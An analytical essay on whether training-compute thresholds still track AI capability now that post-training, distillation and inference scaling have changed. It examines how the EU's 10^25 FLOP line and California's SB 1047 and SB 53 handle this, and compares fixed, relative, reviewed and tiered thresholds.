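OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. To keep to that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

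Epoch AI attributes the saving to new post-training methods, mainly reinforcement learning. A model tries a problem with a checkable answer many times, and training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, they could gain at least as much by tripling post-training compute as by tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and get the same performance. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

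Tripling post-training in this example costs an extra $4 million, and tripling pre-training costs an extra $400 million. A dollar spent on post-training therefore buys about a hundred times as much improvement as a dollar spent on pre-training. That advantage can't last, because post-training soon stops being a small part of the budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training spending tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that started at 1% of the pre-training budget would equal it after eight months, and tripling post-training would then double total spending on training.

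Pre-training still worked, though. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and used it to predict how good GPT-4.5 should be with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted, but it was poor value compared with a smaller model that had more post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments to give GPT-4.5 as much post-training.

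SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone, and all these models have the same original pre-training compute.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Which model used more compute may therefore depend on whether experiments are counted. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that final runs accounted for only 18% of the chip-hours used to train and develop the Olmo 3 models.

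### Post-training's share of the compute

The few available figures for post-training's share of compute vary too widely to give a typical value for 2026. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives a higher share for a coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5.

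| Model | Share of compute after the base model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | Chip-hours reported by DeepSeek |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About half | Report cited by Ord |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 8% | Chip-hours measured by Morrison and colleagues, who count one stage of fine-tuning as part of the base |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% | Cursor's own figure, which includes further pre-training |

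Cursor's training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 accounts for the other 15%, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot AI did. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training was reasonable for a model like DeepSeek-V3, but it would leave out about half of Grok 4's compute.

Counting the compute used in reinforcement learning isn't straightforward either, because the formula C ≈ 6ND is for a model that learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write the text, which takes about two more operations per parameter for each token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore uses 8 instead of 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10, because in its method a second, reference model also processes every token. Using 10 gives a result 25%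 higher than using 8, within the 30% error that the European Commission allows.

Estimates from chip-hours can be even less accurate. Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, treating an hour of reinforcement learning like an hour of pre-training would overestimate its FLOP twofold. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips updating Olmo 3 sat idle about three-quarters of the time while other chips wrote answers, so post-training probably accounts for less than 8% of Olmo 3's FLOP.

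Even an exact count of training compute would add together operations that improve a model by very different amounts. In Epoch AI's example, a little extra reinforcement learning replaces a lot of pre-training. But Ord writes that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on Grok 4's post-training without improving its performance much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient at that scale.

### How a stronger model makes a smaller one cheap to train

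When a model learns from ordinary text, each example shows only which token came next. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model can supply the probability it gives to every other token, so the "student" learns which alternatives were nearly right. The teacher can also write worked solutions of a kind rare on the web. The student learns more from each example, so it can reach a given level of ability with less training.

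DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Training both models took about 103% of the compute used to train the teacher alone.

Olmo 3 is a recent model that learned partly from text written by other models. Morrison and colleagues report that its developers used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate training data and filter out practice problems that were too easy. Those chips aren't directly comparable with the H100s used for training, but emissions give a rough comparison. Generating the data emitted about 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 647 tonnes for all the final training runs together. A compute count that left out data generation could therefore miss a large part of the total. But Olmo 3 also had a full pre-training run, so these figures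 don't show how much compute the generated data saved.

A model can also be its own teacher. When Composer 2.5 tried to use a software tool that didn't exist, Cursor added a hint listing the available tools, which improved the model's next prediction. Cursor then trained the model to make the improved prediction without the hint. The teacher's training compute was already part of Composer 2.5's total.

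### Whether the teacher's compute should count

When a separate teacher model generates the training data, a student's total training compute depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher with 500 billion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains only on those tokens.

| What counts | Student's total (FLOP) |
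|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^22 |
| That, plus writing the tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The largest total is more than 1,600 times the smallest. The European Commission's guidelines correspond to the middle row, unless the generated data are publicly accessible.

Epoch AI asks whether a student model's training compute should include its teacher's, but doesn't answer. A reason to include it is that the student may have learned a dangerous ability from the teacher, which nobody could tell from the student's own 6 × 10^22 FLOP. But one teacher can train thousands of students, and a spam filter that learned from a few of its outputs would then count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The student's developer also may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, and the teacher may itself have learned from other models.

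It is probably better to leave the teacher's training compute out of the total and record separately which model the student learned from. The teacher's abilities are a better guide to the student's than any sum of their compute.

### Paying at run time instead of in training

Besides reasoning at length, some systems make many attempts at a problem and choose the best one. The developer pays for training once, but the extra reasoning costs money every time the model uses it.

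Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a rule of thumb for this trade in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, where the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

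The rule is too imprecise to use as a measurement. In his later report, Ord writes that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Over four tenfold steps, the same model's equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28. The gains are largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and performance often reaches a plateau, after which more reasoning doesn't help. Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. This suggests the plateau is moving, but o3 was a different model, so the comparison doesn't show what o1-mini would gain from 10,000 times as much reasoning.

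Whether extra reasoning costs less than a larger training run depends on how many answers someone needs. A model with 10 billion active parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, it uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. An answer with 10,000 times as much reasoning takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is a little over an hour on one H100 running at only 5% of its peak speed, or about $2. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion at $14 million per 10^25 FLOP. Someone with a single hard question therefore avoids almost all the cost of the larger run, while a company that answered a billion such questions would spend more than $2 billion on reasoning.

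Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of running a model at any fixed level of capability also drops quickly, although harder tasks often need expensive reasoning. On AISI's hardened cyber range, for instance, the median successful attack cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra.

Inference compute is hard to include in a threshold because a model has one training total but no single inference total. In work published by Forethought, Ord argues that existing thresholds are meant to separate dangerous objects from safe ones, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, though he concedes this would blur a clear line.

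Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Under his scheme, cloud companies would report customers whose inference on a model exceeded its training compute by a set amount, unless the customer was trusted or had permission. He also doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute" can easily cover reasoning models. The Commission has since partly addressed this doubt by counting later training stages, including compute used to generate examples, but it does not count the reasoning a model does for its users.

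Such a count would measure how much a model is used better than how dangerous it is. Fifty billion ordinary answers from the 10-billion-parameter model would use as much compute as its training did, while one answer with 10,000 times the usual reasoning would use about a five-millionth as much. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous uses might not need extraordinary amounts of compute, and that monitoring would be more intrusive because someone would have to find out what the compute was for. Testing the model with plenty of compute for reasoning seems more informative, and Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk.

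### What a high or low total still indicates

Caputo worried that pre-training would reach a ceiling as good data ran out, so that many companies would catch up with the leaders and training compute would no longer distinguish them. So far the leading developers have kept building larger models. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Even at the H100 speed assumed earlier, that many chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. This fits Epoch AI's 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, but confirming it from the number of chips would also require knowing how long the run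 lasted.

A stronger base model also makes post-training work better. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing the model's pre-training error improved its results after reinforcement learning. Cursor had done well by improving another company's model, but it is now training a much larger one from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. That is a serious obstacle to running thousands of attacks, but much less of one to getting a single answer.

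Ord and Caputo both still consider compute relevant. Ord expects the most capable models to remain among those with the most compute, because large models benefit from longer reasoning too. Caputo calls heavy spending on compute "a reasonably reliable source of capabilities improvements". A high total is therefore still a good reason to examine a model for new abilities, but a low total is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless, because the model may have been trained using a strong teacher model or may be able to reason at great length.

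Ranking models by compute has also become less precise near the top. In Epoch AI's illustration, the developer that relies on post-training spends $22 million, about 11% of the $202 million that the same performance would otherwise cost. Heim and Koessler mention the option of setting a threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute, which would only just include the cheaper model.

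## How the disagreement blocks agreement on a number

A legislature that sets a compute threshold has to choose a number without knowing how long it will stay useful. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. How soon a developer can match it below the line depends on how fast the compute needed falls and on whether the line moves:

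| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time until the ability fits under a fixed line of 10^25 | Time if the line rises fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' long-run average | 2.9 years | 11 months |
| 3-fold | The historical estimate for 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest figure | 7 months | 5 months |

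The last column starts the line at 10^25 and raises it about as fast as the largest training runs have grown.

Changing a law takes about as long as some of these delays. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, but the European Commission could not fine anyone under the rules it triggers until August 2026. At every rate in the table except the slowest, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the threshold would have needed less than 10^25 before then. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, took much less time, about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. In California, nearly 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 and the signing of its successor, SB 53, in September 2025.

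If the cost of training a model with a given ability fell threefold a year, a legislature would have time to notice a new ability, debate it and amend the threshold before cheaper models with the same ability escaped scrutiny. If the cost fell sixtyfold a year, those models would arrive before even the Omnibus could have passed. Someone who believes the slower rate can therefore accept a fixed threshold with occasional amendments, while someone who believes the faster rate needs either a much lower threshold from the start or a regulator with the power to change it within weeks.

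This disagreement matters less if the threshold rises over time, because the delay then varies only between 5 and 11 months. But even if methods improve slowly, society would have less than a year to adapt before regulators stopped examining every new model with the ability.

### Two people looking at the same threshold

Uncertainty about where danger begins makes agreement even harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anna thinks danger begins somewhere between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and considers every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. Ben is uncertain in the same way, but his range is 10^26 to 10^30. Both want to know the chance that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could be dangerous.

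If L is the exponent at the bottom of a person's range, the chance after t years is

P = (25 − L + t × log₁₀ a) / 4

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. Anna's answer today is one in four, because one of her four orders of magnitude lies below 10^25. Ben's is zero. After two years of tenfold progress, both ranges have moved down by two orders of magnitude, so Anna's chance is three in four and Ben's is one in four.

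| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 0% |
| In two years, at 3-fold a year | 49% | 0% |
| In two years, at 10-fold a year | 75% | 25% |
| In two years, at 60-fold a year | 100% | 64% |

At the tenfold rate, Ben will be as worried in two years as Anna is now, so they disagree only about when the threshold will have to fall. At the threefold rate, he will take more than four years to reach her current level of worry, which is long enough for him to regard her proposal as a mistake rather than a precaution.

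They would also pick different numbers. If each accepted a 10% chance of missing the danger, Anna would set the line at about 2.5 × 10^24 and Ben at about 2.5 × 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two, so Anna thinks it is too high and Ben thinks it is too low.

The illustration assumes an even spread for convenience, and no evidence supports that shape. It also treats danger as a single point, although AI might start to help with hacking at 10^25 and become able to run a company without people at 10^32. But a more realistic version would give Anna and Ben more to disagree about, because they would first have to choose which danger the line is for.

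### A missed danger against a needless burden

Anna and Ben could agree on every probability and still choose different thresholds, because raising a threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives a median forecast that 77 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 24 will have passed 10^26. Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would therefore exempt about 53 models.

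Suppose that scrutinising each of them costs $2 million, an invented figure, for a total of $106 million. The scrutiny is worth that much if it has more than about a 1% chance of preventing a $10 billion cyberattack, or more than about a 0.01% chance of preventing a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell 0.01% from 0.1%, so whether the scrutiny seems worth the money depends mostly on which disaster a person has in mind.

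The burden is uncertain too. Besides paying for tests and paperwork, Kumar and Manning think companies might decide not to release some models in Europe. The people who lose out would include customers who never find out what they missed. But companies can estimate their own compliance costs and take the figure to their governments, whereas the people a disaster would harm can't be identified in advance to lobby for the scrutiny that might prevent it.

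The burden of a compute threshold also depends on what crossing it requires, so two governments that argue about a number before agreeing on those requirements may have different burdens in mind.

### The European Union keeps 10^25

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission is supposed to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which can fill in or update details of a law without a full new legislative process.

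More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Article contains no rule for choosing between these reasons when they conflict.

Other official language supports raising the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as those posed by the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or by other models with an equivalent impact. The second category could still cover a cheap model that is just as dangerous.

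Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Some industry lobbyists asked for 10^26. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model poses a systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

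Bengio's support for a revision does not amount to support for the French and German position. A right of rebuttal makes a compute threshold more tolerable at any level, because the developer of a harmless model can be exempted. A government could combine this right with a higher threshold to relieve companies or with a lower one to catch more dangers.

The Act already contains a version of this right, but it doesn't favour the developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that the developer bears the burden of proof and that the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer should therefore have an easier case with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 10^26. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the legal conditions,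 so it isn't safe to wait for the answer before preparing to comply. The developer also has to show that its model lacks certain abilities, which is much harder than showing that a model has them. A startup might therefore have to pay for the same tests it would have avoided under a higher threshold.

The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was lower on the list. That order is awkward because it is hard to say what a new number should achieve without clearer criteria. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, with tens of models expected to pass 10^25 within months.

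The Omnibus could have settled the question in the law itself, but it left Article 51 unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement. The Commission can still amend the threshold by delegated act, subject to the same checks. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power.

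As of December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold, so 10^25 still applies. About 17 months have passed since the French and German pressure became public. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they grew about tenfold in that time, and a threshold meant to keep pace with them should have risen to about 10^26. A threshold meant to keep covering the same abilities should have fallen to about 4 × 10^23 if the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200, and keeping the current one satisfies neither side.

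### Single models and the most advanced companies

Supporters of a higher threshold can point out that the Commission may still designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk. There is little evidence so far of how well this works. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but as of December 2026 it doesn't seem to have published one, and no Commission page seems to announce any designation. One unofficial website describes a designation in May 2026, but the Commission's pages don't confirm it.

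Designation would also be slow to undo. A developer must wait six months after the decision before asking the Commission to reassess its model, and must give detailed new reasons. That may make officials cautious about using the power on a small company. But if they don't use it, raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would leave a gap. A successor to GLM-5 trained with three times as much compute would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption would cover that model today but not after the rise, however good it was at hacking.

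The Commission has already concentrated on fewer companies than its number implies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said it had sent requests for safety information to about ten companies with the most advanced models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright and training data to about 20 companies by her account, or more than 30 according to Mondaq.

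This looks a little like a relative threshold that officials apply by judgment. It keeps the workload manageable without a new law, but the legal duties still apply to every developer above the legal threshold, including those that received no letter. Developers also can't rely on it when planning, because the Commission could widen the group at any time.

Virkkunen's remarks also show why the Commission might hesitate to move the threshold in either direction. She warned that fierce competition could lead companies to release products they hadn't tested enough. She also said it was most important to speed up the development of Europe's own models, so that Europe doesn't depend on American and Chinese ones. A lower threshold might encourage testing but slow European development, and a higher one might do the opposite.

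### California keeps the number and changes the duties

SB 1047 combined a compute test of 10^26 FLOP with a cost test of $100 million. Supporters and opponents disagreed about which developers it would soon cover. Transformer argued that a slowly rising threshold would affect only a handful of the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Opponents expected that within a few years ordinary startups would train models with as much compute as the frontier models of 2024.

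The cost test would have addressed much of that worry by raising the effective threshold as compute got cheaper. At $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.49 each year, Epoch AI's estimate for the years before the shortage, the cost test would have replaced the compute test as the binding limit after about ten months.

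Startups that modify other companies' models had more reason for concern. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model, while fine-tuning with less would have produced a derivative of the original. At the same price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $42 million, far more than most companies spent on adapting a model in 2024. But post-training has since become a much larger part of development, so the fine-tuning threshold could have begun to matter sooner than the main one.

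The cost test would also have protected startups whether or not their models were dangerous, because a developer that spent $14 million to match a model that cost $140 million would have met neither test.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection supports a lower threshold or a different kind of test. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved most of its reporting duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, so it still leaves out the small models he had worried about.

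SB 53 imposed lighter duties than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year, while SB 53 relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. The exact threshold therefore mattered less to companies near it.

The revenue test also made agreement easier because nobody had to derive it from a theory of danger. Legislators can see which companies earn more than $500 million, and better training methods don't make that figure obsolete. People who expected the compute needed to fall threefold each year and people who expected it to fall sixtyfold could both accept the test. It measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, and California kept its existing number for how much compute is dangerous.

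### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning built their forecast from total compute. They assumed that compute for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4-fold and 6.3-fold). They also assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. They ran this simulation 1,000 times to get a range for each year.

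| Median forecast, with 90% interval | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10^27 by year's end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

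The table somewhat exaggerates how much less burdensome the relative line is, because the rows for fixed lines count every model released so far, while the row for the relative line counts only new ones. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, compared with 15 for the relative line. The difference is still large, and it is growing.

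The early counts fit the forecast well. In April 2025, there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. The median forecast implies about 29 and 2 by then, assuming the number of models grew evenly through the year. But this comparison covers less than four months of a four-year forecast, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable count for late 2026.

Most of the forecast's weaknesses make it too low. It relies on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, and it doesn't include companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it. However, it does count some models that won't be subject to the AI Act because they will never reach the European market. The largest doubt is that compute may not be divided among models in 2028 as it was before 2024, since developers have moved compute from pre-training to post-training and to running their models.

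Part of the relative line's stability also comes from looking at medians. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator staffed to examine 15 models a year could easily face half or twice that number.

### Scheduled reviews

A law can require regulators to reconsider the threshold at fixed intervals, so that it doesn't stay in place only through neglect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an annual review leaves the threshold at most three times too high for that ability, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of where danger begins. If it falls sixtyfold, the threshold could be 60 times too high by the next review.

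Reviews do little to resolve disagreement, because officials who can't agree whether to raise or lower a number can review it every year and leave it unchanged. The EU's experience since July 2025 suggests this. A legislature could instead write an automatic change into the law, such as cutting the number to a third of its value each year unless the regulator intervenes. That would shift the advantage from those who prefer the existing number to those who prefer the schedule, so the two sides would have to agree on whether the number should rise or fall before they could pass it.

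### Relative lines

A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model would avoid a debate over each new number and keep the workload fairly steady. Developers would need to know in advance whether they were covered. Under a method Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would take the largest existing model as the reference at the start of each three-month period. Any model trained during that period would be covered if it used at least a tenth as much compute.

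The regulator would have to know how much compute the largest model took, which leading developers no longer publish. It would therefore need the power to demand the figure, and announcing the threshold would reveal something about it. One company could also change everyone else's obligations. If it trained a model with ten times as much compute as any before, the threshold would rise to the previous record and exempt most of its competitors from scrutiny, although their models would be no safer.

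Ben has good reason to like a relative line because he expects new dangers to come from ever larger models. Anna has no such reason, since the line rises while the compute needed for the danger she fears is falling. Choosing a relative line therefore means taking Ben's side, even though it looks neutral.

### Several tiers

Tiers come closer to a compromise, because they allow different duties to start at different thresholds. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, thresholds at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 would divide the 165 models expected in 2028 into groups of 84, 54 and 27. The 84 smallest might need only a notice and a short summary of test results, the next 54 a full set of dangerous-capability tests, and the 27 largest outside evaluation and strong protection against theft. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models as one response to the growing number of models.

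The threshold for a top tier could rise with the largest models while the threshold for a bottom tier fell as methods improved, so each side would have a threshold that addresses its concern. Anna and Ben would still argue about how strict the bottom tier should be, but a mistake there would matter less if that tier mainly required a cheap test for one known danger.

But the bottom tier would come to include many models. The database that Kumar and Manning used already contained 54 models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, and it omits many models of that size. If a threshold started at 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10^23 in 2028. At today's price of $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000. Even a cheap test would then apply to university laboratories and very small companies, and the regulator would have trouble finding them all.
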